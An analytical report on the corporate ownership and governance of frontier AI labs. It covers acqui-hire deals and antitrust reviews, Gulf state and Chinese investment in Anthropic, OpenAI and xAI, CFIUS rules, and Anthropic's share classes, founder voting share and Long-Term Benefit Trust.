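The start-ups still existed afterwards, but without the people who had made them competitors. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) describes the company left behind in such deals as effectively a shell. Investors get money from the licence fee, and the founders get new jobs. Employees who aren't hired and customers who chose the start-up because it was independent have much less bargaining power.

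The structure also avoids much of the usual antitrust review. American law restricts buying a company's shares or assets when the purchase may substantially reduce competition, and companies must report most deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and a start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology.

### Could this happen to a larger lab?

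A lab that depends on one large partner may already have licensed its models to that partner, which could then continue the lab's work by hiring its staff. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied the computers they ran on. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft would have needed only the staff, and it was offering to hire them.

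The usual protections against a takeover don't help much when a competitor hires away a lab's staff. OpenAI's nonprofit can refuse to sell the company, and Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders, but neither can stop researchers from resigning. A lab might sue a partner that recruits them, but Inflection agreed to give up its right to sue Microsoft in exchange for less than 5% of the total Microsoft paid.

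A successful lab's share price protects it better, because its employees and its partner both own shares that they want to see rise. Amazon, for example, would lose a lot of money on its Anthropic shares if it hired away most of the company's staff. The danger grows when a lab is failing, because by then the shares have lost much of their value and the staff are looking for jobs anyway. A partner could then get the people and the technology for a fraction of what the lab was once worth.

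The price would depend on who else could bid. A struggling lab whose models run on three clouds has at least three possible buyers, each with computers ready for its researchers. If one partner has the only broad licence and supplies most of the compute, other bidders have less to gain, so the partner can offer a lower price.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba, which sells cloud services and develops the Qwen family of AI models, has funded a competing AI lab without absorbing it. In the year to March 2024, it invested about $800 million in Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, for about 36% of the company.

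Alibaba's percentage stake in Moonshot was more than twice Google's in Anthropic. Salop and O'Brien's work on partial ownership implies that such a stake gave Alibaba less reason to compete hard against Moonshot than against other labs. Moonshot owns no part of Alibaba, so it had no such reason to hold back.

The 36% figure is more than two and a half years old. Alibaba's share has probably fallen since then, because Moonshot has raised money from others, including Tencent, another Chinese company with its own models. Moonshot still develops and releases Kimi, so Alibaba's investment has helped pay for a competitor to Qwen, though it may also have discouraged Alibaba from trying to drive Moonshot out of business.

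### What the FTC found in the cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), but removed many names and numbers to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns.

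The documents confirmed that partners wanted to learn from the labs. One cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one cloud company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. In at least one partnership, one company's employees worked inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. Another respondent discussed the risk that a cloud company would clone its partner's research.

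The cloud companies also received commercial information. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Another expected its partnership to give it a "crystal ball" showing what computing infrastructure AI would need in future years. Such information helps a company decide what data centres to build, but it could also help it choose which of its partner's products to copy.

Some contracts limited how labs could sell their models. At least one lab couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or reserve substantially better models for its own customers. These terms stop a lab from using its best models to draw customers away from its partner. At least one partner also received advance notice of important decisions.

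In return, the labs received discounts on computing power, some much larger than those advertised publicly, along with engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. FTC staff couldn't say whether other large customers had negotiated similar discounts. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and wrote that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies.

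The commissioners disagreed about how far to go beyond these facts. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said the partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of things they need. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who soon succeeded her, voted to publish the report. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called its section on possible harms speculation, since the study had covered only three partnerships in under a year. He still wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers.

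### British reviews and Microsoft's observer seat

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether deals like these counted as mergers. Under British law, the CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, even without a majority stake, if the businesses are large enough in Britain.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection could be reviewed as a merger, because hiring the team and licensing its technology had transferred part of the business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and wasn't a strong competitor. The decision gave regulators a useful precedent for treating the hiring of a team as a possible merger.

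The CMA dropped its case on Amazon and Anthropic the same month because Anthropic's British business was too small. In November it found that Google's shares and cloud contracts hadn't given it material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it closed its longest review, of Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepted that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but found that this had not become control, partly because OpenAI was depending less on Microsoft for computing power.

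So the CMA decided against a full review of three of these four deals on grounds of size or control, without having to decide whether they harmed competition. The findings are also partly out of date, because Anthropic's revenue was much smaller in 2024 and it signed its current contracts with Amazon and Google later.

Microsoft gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress, but press reports attributed the decision to antitrust pressure. According to the FTC, a company spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings for stakeholders. Leaving the board did not affect Microsoft's licence or its cloud contract.

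### The proposal to make Google sell

The US Justice Department went further than the CMA. After winning a case against Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in internet search, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Chatbots were beginning to compete with search engines, and the department didn't want Google to gain influence over the companies most likely to challenge it.

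Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, which would help its larger competitors, including Google. Anthropic had an interest in protecting its share price, but the argument was reasonable. Buyers offer less when they know an owner has to sell, and their price affects what the next investors will pay.

The Justice Department dropped the demand the following month and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. It accepted that a ban might have unintended consequences while the industry was changing quickly. The judge's ruling on remedies in September 2025 did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

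A forced sale of Google's stake would be possible now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, but it would be enormous. At the IPO price, the stake was worth nearly $150 billion, well over what Anthropic raised from the public in the offering.

### Regulators return to hiring deals in 2026

FTC chairman Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to check whether companies used hiring deals to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). His colleague Mark Meador said the FTC could investigate such deals even if the companies had filed nothing (Bloomberg, *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026). Meador also worried that a company might hire people mainly to keep them away from competitors.

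In March the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). By June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting them before they closed but was still studying whether it had the legal tools to address them. According to Torys, the European Commission is encouraging member states to refer such deals to it even when they fall below the usual thresholds.

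The most prominent known investigation is the Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq, a company that designs AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia could face a fine, but Stanciuc thinks the government is unlikely to undo the deal. To do so, it would have to show that the deal worked like a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others.

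Nvidia has since tried an ordinary purchase, agreeing to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important way of distributing AI (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). This gives large companies a reason to prefer licensing and hiring, since the government can stop a purchase before it closes but can't easily send researchers back after they have changed jobs.

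### Do competitors' stakes weaken competition?

Shishene Jing, a former FTC employee who worked on the partnership study, argues that cloud companies tie their investments to cloud purchases, so a smaller cloud company may lose a lab's business simply because it doesn't have billions to invest. She also worries that Nvidia could favour labs it partly owns when chips are scarce, though she knows of no public evidence that it has.

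US law might not stop Nvidia from doing that. As Jing explains, a court would usually require proof that a company had given up profitable business solely to harm a competitor. A supplier that favours a lab it partly owns can offer the gain on its shares as an innocent-sounding explanation, as in the earlier example of two labs bidding for the same chips.

Jing's argument about smaller cloud companies was stronger a few years ago. OpenAI now buys from CoreWeave and Anthropic from Akamai, so the big investors haven't shut smaller companies out. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* went much further, claiming that the FTC's study had found nothing disturbing. That claim is hard to reconcile with a cloud company planning to train its own models on its partner's output.

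The FTC's documents contain evidence for both sides. At one cloud company, executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a lab, so the investment may have delayed a new competitor. But the company that called its partnerships a bridge was using them to become a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now develop their own models, so any delay was temporary.

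Siegler describes large technology companies' stakes in AI labs as hedges that pay off if the companies' own AI projects fail. A company therefore has a reason to fund a lab that might beat it, as Google and Amazon did with Anthropic after FTX collapsed. If regulators had banned such investments by competitors in 2023, Google might face one fewer serious challenger today.

That argument is weaker for Anthropic now that it has plenty of other investors, but it still applies to new labs that nobody else will fund. A regulator could let a competitor invest in such a lab and still restrict what the competitor may learn from the lab and which of its staff it may hire. Access to information and hiring caused the harm in the Scale and Inflection deals, and neither required a large stake.

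## Foreign governments and other shareholders a lab would not choose

Shares are property, so they can pass to people the lab never vetted. Anthropic chose Google as an investor, but the creditors of a failed cryptocurrency exchange got to decide who would own several per cent of the company.

### The sale of FTX's shares

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its new managers had to sell its assets to repay customers, including Anthropic shares that had cost about $500 million. By early 2024 the estate held about 7.8% of Anthropic. A judge approved the sale that February, after FTX compromised with a group of customers who had objected, according to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*.

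The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains that Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but took no part in the sale itself. The company used this power against one country, Saudi Arabia. Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report, cites a source who said Anthropic's executives gave national security as the reason.

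In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists the trading firm Jane Street as buying $100 million worth. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares, about 3% of Anthropic. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi.

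Anthropic turned away one Gulf monarchy and let another become a significant shareholder. It hasn't publicly explained the difference. Voting power can't be the reason, because FTX's shares carried no votes regardless of who held them. Anthropic apparently believed in 2024 that some governments shouldn't own even non-voting shares.

The FTX estate also had to sell its 7.8% stake in Anthropic at a bad time, because FTX's customers needed their money back. If later funding rounds had halved that stake, the remainder would have been worth about $43 billion at Anthropic's 2026 offer price. Most of the gain went to the buyers.

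### Amodei's case for taking Gulf money

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quoted his message at length.

He starts from the claims that the Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest and that without access to this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The extracts assume that Anthropic should stay there. Someone who thinks the world would be no worse off with Anthropic in fifth place has no reason to accept the rest of his argument.

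Amodei distinguishes between owning shares in a lab and hosting its computers. He calls chips and data centres part of the AI "supply chain" and thinks it is dangerous to hand them to authoritarian governments, which could use them to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would give these governments a return but no chips or data centres. Anthropic would therefore accept such investment while still opposing large training centres in the region.

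This distinction is reasonable because a government can seize a data centre on its own soil, cut off its power or try to copy the models inside, but owning shares gives it none of these powers. But the distinction depends on the investment remaining purely financial, and Amodei admits that it might not. Investors who may pay for future rounds have "some soft power", he writes, which makes their other requests "a bit harder to resist". He also worries that the largest sums might be unavailable to a lab that refuses those requests. He proposes to find out how much Anthropic can raise without agreeing to them, which he guesses is "many billions", and then "hold firm".

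Amodei also concedes that the investment would probably enrich dictators. "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", he writes, is a difficult principle to run a business on. He is right that no large company could follow it consistently. A publicly traded lab can't vet everyone who buys its shares or stop a dictator's pension fund from owning an index fund that holds them. But Anthropic could have rejected that principle and still followed a narrower rule, such as not soliciting money from authoritarian states. Its treatment of Saudi Arabia in 2024 came close to that.

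When a lab's shares enrich a dictator, the size of the gain matters more than the principle. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts the profit of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, at $20 billion after Anthropic's share sale. Abu Dhabi's state funds hold well over $1.5 trillion by most estimates, so the gain is roughly 1% of what they already had. If Anthropic had refused the investment, MGX could have put the same money into OpenAI or xAI and probably made a good profit there too. Enriching dictators therefore seems a weaker objection to accepting their investment than giving them influence.

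Amodei also writes in the memo that Anthropic had wanted the US government to ban big data centres in the Gulf, because without a ban each lab would gain by getting closer to Gulf governments than its rivals. Its effort to get one failed. He argues that it is consistent to want something banned for everyone and then to do it reluctantly once everyone else does.

That is often true. A company can lobby for a carbon tax and still burn gas until the tax arrives. But Anthropic had sought a ban on data centres, and Amodei still refused to build those. He was proposing something milder to make up for the disadvantage of refusing. This kind of reasoning is dangerous because it has no natural stopping point. If a competitor goes further next year, there is a new reason to follow. Amodei had evidently seen the problem, since he titled that part of his memo "Erosion of Standards".

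### Was it a reversal?

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Anthropic's leaders of "singing a dramatically different tune". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's earlier claim that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Kurko (2025) notes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that the line comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

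Taken literally, the essay and the memo don't conflict, because a shareholder without influence doesn't set terms and the memo still opposes giving authoritarian states the hardware. The decision to keep Saudi money out of the FTX sale better supports the critics. In 2024 Anthropic treated a nonvoting stake as a national security problem, and sixteen months later it presented such stakes as the safe option. WIRED noted that the company hadn't said whether its view of Saudi Arabia had changed.

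Amodei's forecast about money turned out to be too pessimistic. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Gulf funds joined all three rounds, but so did dozens of other investors, and it is hard to believe that the rounds would have failed without Gulf money. The forecast was still sensible in July 2025, because Amodei couldn't have known how much Anthropic would raise. Investors had last valued the company at $61.5 billion, about a sixteenth of its value in May 2026.

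### Who invested in Anthropic, and with what rights

The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages more than $580 billion for the Qatari state, came first. Anthropic named it as a significant investor in the September 2025 round, and the fund bought more shares in the next two rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) said Anthropic had "previously ignored" Middle Eastern state money. That is true of Anthropic's own fundraising, though Abu Dhabi had already bought shares through FTX.

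MGX followed as one of several co-leaders of the February 2026 round. The May round announcement published by GIC (2026) also lists MGX as a significant investor.

Neither fund's rights are public, and the opening pages of Anthropic's share-sale filing don't show whether the Gulf funds hold voting or non-voting shares. The difference would matter little, by a rough calculation. At the offer price, a $20 billion gain implies that MGX owned around 2% of Anthropic, or a little less if Varghese used the higher price at which shares later traded. If all those shares carried votes, MGX would have about 1.4% of the votes, against 50.1% for the founders.

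A shareholder's access to information could matter more than its votes. A fund that helps lead a round usually gets regular financial reports, and it may ask for more. It isn't known whether MGX or Qatar asked for more or, if so, how Anthropic replied.

No Gulf fund is on the list that Lichtenberg gives of the companies that bought shares privately alongside the November 2026 public offering.

### MGX and its chairman

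MGX owns part of several frontier labs. Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, set it up in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both MGX and G42. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) identifies him as Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler. He became the UAE's national security adviser in 2016 and has overseen the country's security services.

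MGX invests outside money as well as the state's. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. They include pension funds and state funds, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜). These outside investors expect a return, which gives MGX a reason to behave like a financial investor, but a fund can earn a good return and also serve its government. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic's shares began trading.

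MGX also backs data centres that supply computing power to labs, so it gains when they rent more. Abu Dhabi's own AI models take little business from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the payoff formula, MGX has a positive stake, positive compute sales and almost nothing to lose from competition. It looks like a better-aligned partner than Google on every term, but the formula leaves out whatever a government might want from AI besides money.

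A 2013 study by the economists Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar suggests what that could be. They found that sovereign funds with politicians involved in running them were much more likely to invest at home. For a Gulf fund in the AI business, that means building data centres in the Gulf, which is what Amodei expected such investors to ask for.

### Gulf money at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI went further than Anthropic by accepting both money and data centres. MGX joined its October 2024 funding round and became a financial backer of the Stargate data centres in January 2025. Four months later, OpenAI announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that G42 is building. MGX then co-led the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

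Musk's xAI took money from more Gulf states than either competitor did. MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman all invested in late 2024. So did Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company, Kingdom Holding, in which the Saudi state fund owns a minority stake. In November 2025 xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Three months later Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI.

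These holdings became SpaceX shares when Musk merged the two companies. EnterpriseAM reported that Kingdom Holding's own shares rose about 54% in the first months of 2026, helped by excitement over SpaceX's upcoming stock market listing.

| Lab | Gulf investors | Data centre in the Gulf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | ATIC (2024), Qatar Investment Authority (from 2025), MGX (from 2026) | Opposed in the 2025 memo |
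| OpenAI | MGX (from 2024) | Abu Dhabi, announced May 2025 |
| xAI | Kingdom Holding, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority (2024), Humain (2026) | Saudi Arabia, announced November 2025 |

### How the United States reviews foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It can examine a foreign investment in an American company, impose conditions, or ask the president to block or reverse it. Most investors aren't required to notify the committee, but if they don't, it can open a review years after the deal closes.

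CFIUS has long had power over deals that give a foreigner control of a company. A 2018 law extended its reach to some minority investments, of any size, in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Large AI labs very likely qualify, if only because of what their users tell them. CFIUS can review such an investment if the foreign investor gets any of these:

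- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a part in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, beyond voting its shares

An investor that gets none of them, and has no other form of control, is generally outside the committee's power. Financial reports don't count as technical information, so a passive fund can still follow a lab's revenue closely. Giving up a board seat also saves the lab and the fund months of questions from the committee, so both have a reason to keep Gulf stakes passive that is unrelated to Amodei's worries about dictators.

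CFIUS sets no fixed percentage for control and instead considers whether an investor can decide important matters through votes or a contract. It exempts holdings of up to 10% of the votes from this test only if the investor bought them purely as a passive investment. Notification is compulsory when a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor that is buying 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. It is also compulsory in some cases involving export-controlled technology. No Gulf fund is known to be near that 25% level at a frontier lab.

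The committee has acted against a Gulf investor in AI at least once. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small chip designer that Altman had backed. Prosperity7 had led a funding round at Rain AI, and lead investors often get the kind of access to a company that allows the committee to review the investment.

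CFIUS reviews investments, so it has no say when a lab only rents a data centre abroad. The US government controls that through export licences for the chips. CFIUS reviews are also triggered by formal rights, so informal pressure from an investor doesn't count. For example, a fund's chairman could tell a lab's chief executive that he would like a data centre in his country, and that his fund is considering the next funding round, without exercising any right the committee would recognise.

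### Chinese owners

No American law bans Chinese citizens or companies outright from owning shares in an AI lab. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) applies the same tests to everyone, but its assessment of the risk depends on who is buying. In February 2025 President Trump instructed it to restrict investment by people and companies connected with China in strategic American industries, including AI, and promised faster reviews to investors from allied countries if they limited their ties to China. A Chinese company seeking a board seat at OpenAI would have almost no chance of approval.

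That policy also affects how Gulf investors behave. G42 used to own shares in Chinese technology companies and run Huawei equipment, which alarmed members of Congress. It sold the shares and agreed to remove the equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The American side of the partnership used G42's wish for access to obtain these changes.

Labs' published rules mostly concern Chinese customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, even if the customer operates elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. OpenAI had blocked access from China in 2024 based on users' location, a restriction that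 a foreign subsidiary can get around more easily.

A rule about customers does not cover shareholders, who can be hard to identify. ProPublica reported in March 2025, citing testimony in a Delaware lawsuit, that SpaceX had let Chinese investors buy its shares as long as the money came through the Cayman Islands or other offshore centres. SpaceX bought xAI almost a year after the report, and anyone who still held such shares then became a part-owner of a frontier lab.

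Stock market listings make unwanted shareholders a more ordinary problem. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, and US rules generally require investors to identify themselves only when they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A stake that large in Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars. Small anonymous shareholders do little harm because they learn nothing that the public doesn't, but Anthropic can no longer veto investors as it did Saudi Arabia in 2024.

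### Does the hope of more money give investors leverage?

Amodei's "soft power" depends on what a lab would lose if the investor stayed out of the next round. Suppose a lab is raising $30 billion and a fund offers $3 billion of it. If the fund withdraws and the lab can replace it only by selling the whole round at a 2% lower share price, the lab must give up about $600 million more in shares to raise the same amount. That is roughly the most it would sacrifice to keep the fund happy. The lab would lose nothing if other investors were ready to pay the original price, but it might not survive if nobody else would invest.

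Between September 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic was near the comfortable end of that range. It took Gulf money three times, and public reporting doesn't link any of those rounds to a data centre in the region. Amodei bet that the funds would invest "many billions" without one, and he seems to have been right, although the amounts aren't public. This was a fairly easy test of Anthropic's firmness, because the funds wanted the shares at least as much as Anthropic wanted the cash.

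At OpenAI and xAI, Gulf investment and data centre projects came within months of each other. This timing is consistent with investors using their leverage, but also with the labs wanting the cheap energy and quick construction that the Gulf offers. The Trump administration was also promoting such projects. No published email or contract shows a Gulf fund making its investment in a lab conditional on a data centre.

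The memo is better evidence that prospective money changes what a lab will accept. Anthropic went from vetoing one Gulf state as an investor to courting two others before it had sold any of them a new share. No fund had to threaten Anthropic, because the prospect of $100 billion was enough. Subtler effects would be nearly impossible to detect from outside. For example, there would be no record if an executive decided not to criticise a government's chip purchases because its fund was considering an investment.

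Anthropic's listing has made Gulf funds easier to replace, because the company can now sell shares to the public. The funds would matter again if the stock market lost confidence in AI while Anthropic still had large bills to pay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and few investors could quickly supply a useful part of that. MGX's whole $49 billion fund, if none of it had been invested elsewhere, would cover about eight months of those payments.

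## Contract terms that limit an investor's influence

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it can't vet the people who buy its shares, so it relies on rules about what shareholders can do. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N shares are claims on the company's value, and the public can buy only Class A. Classes E, F and T carry votes on particular matters but no such claim.

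### Shares without votes

Amazon, Google and the other suppliers that invested alongside the public hold Class N shares in Anthropic. These shares earn the same dividends as Class A shares but, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), have no vote "except as otherwise required by law". Amazon can't use its 14.6% of the company to choose a director or block a merger. Microsoft accepted a similar limit in 1997, when it bought non-voting shares in Apple to rescue the company.

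Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a company generally can't change its charter to worsen the rights of one class of shares unless the owners of that class agree. So Amazon and Google could probably stop Anthropic from singling out their shares for worse treatment, but this gives them no say in how the company runs its business.

A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Without this rule, Amazon would get a lower price because the buyer wouldn't get votes either. The rule stops Amazon from gaining votes by moving shares to a subsidiary, but Amazon could still choose a buyer who shared its aims. A buyer who took Amazon's whole stake would have roughly 8% or 9% of the votes on general matters. Those votes would have little effect while the founders have a majority, but they could matter once the founders no longer have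 one.

### What Amazon's 12% cap covers

According to Lichtenberg, Amazon can convert its convertible notes only while its stake stays at or below 12%, but this cap doesn't limit its total stake. That would explain why the final prospectus lists 14.6% even though Rijo's report on the published contracts mentioned a 12% cap.

That is puzzling because Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon did convert some of its notes for the listing. The two percentages probably count different shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion that exist. But the press's $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each, presumably because it includes shares promised to employees and noteholders. Amazon's shares are less than 11% of that larger total.

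The cap is also poor protection for Anthropic. Lichtenberg writes that Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing, which implies that it could have. A company might limit its own stake to avoid attention from regulators or accounting rules that would make it report part of the lab's losses as its own.

Amazon loses little by waiting to convert its notes. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, and the unconverted ones were worth about $128 billion at the offer price. Converting them all would reduce every other shareholder's stake in Anthropic by about a tenth. Google's, for example, would fall from 13.4% to about 12%. Votes wouldn't change, because Amazon would receive more Class N shares.

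Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's Class N shares before the company's listing. If the purchase had taken Google past an ownership threshold in its contract, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic would have received the full amount either way. The threshold may be the 15% limit that The New York Times reported in 2025 from court documents. A limit like this restricts how much of a lab a partner owns, but the lab can still become more dependent on the partner's money.

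The last projections before the listing were slightly too high because they were based on a price of $74 a share, and Anthropic sold at $83. The suppliers had agreed to spend $26 billion in total, so at the higher price they got 313.3 million shares, 38.1 million fewer than expected, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon's notes give it a fixed number of shares, so the higher price raised their value by $16.6 billion. Anthropic also sold more shares to the public than planned, which reduced both companies' percentages a little further.

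### The founders' share

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, which Anthropic's seven co-founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Class A shareholders divide the other 49.9%. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

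The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together they hold at least a sixth of the Class A shares, which brings their total to at least about 58% of the general vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but giving shares to a charity doesn't always mean giving up the votes. Rijo found that Dario Amodei has permanent authority to vote the shares of two charities.

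A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how Founder LLC votes. If all seven founders did so, they would together own about 0.25% of Anthropic but hold a majority of the general vote. With so little to gain from a rise in the share price, they might find it easier to turn down profitable but dangerous work, but they would also lose very little if they ran the company badly. In Hart's example, a founder with 10% of the cash keeps a project going for his own satisfaction, and a smaller stake makes this problem worse.

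The founders can lose control in two ways. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders can decide the matter. The share also ceases to exist once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Reuters wrote that successors also count towards the minimum of three, so the share could outlast the founders' careers.

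### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has seven directors. The founders can choose the three elected by general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its Class T share. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so a rise in its share price shouldn't affect their judgement.

The trust has room for five trustees and had four at the time of the listing. They were Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before choosing a new trustee, they must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, one of the founders.

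No investor can appoint a trustee, so a partner can't get control of the board by buying more shares. But this doesn't ensure that the trustees will put safety first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is best known for work on the risks of advanced AI, which supports his description.

The trust also has less direct power than some accounts suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trustees stop a decision by choosing directors who will vote against it. Anthropic's pre-listing charter also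 required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust can lose its majority on the board when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust still hadn't replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive, so he and two other directors could have outvoted the trust's three.

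### How the trust can lose its powers

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such override in the charter before the listing. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. This led loops to infer that any override had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its share-sale filing later that month.

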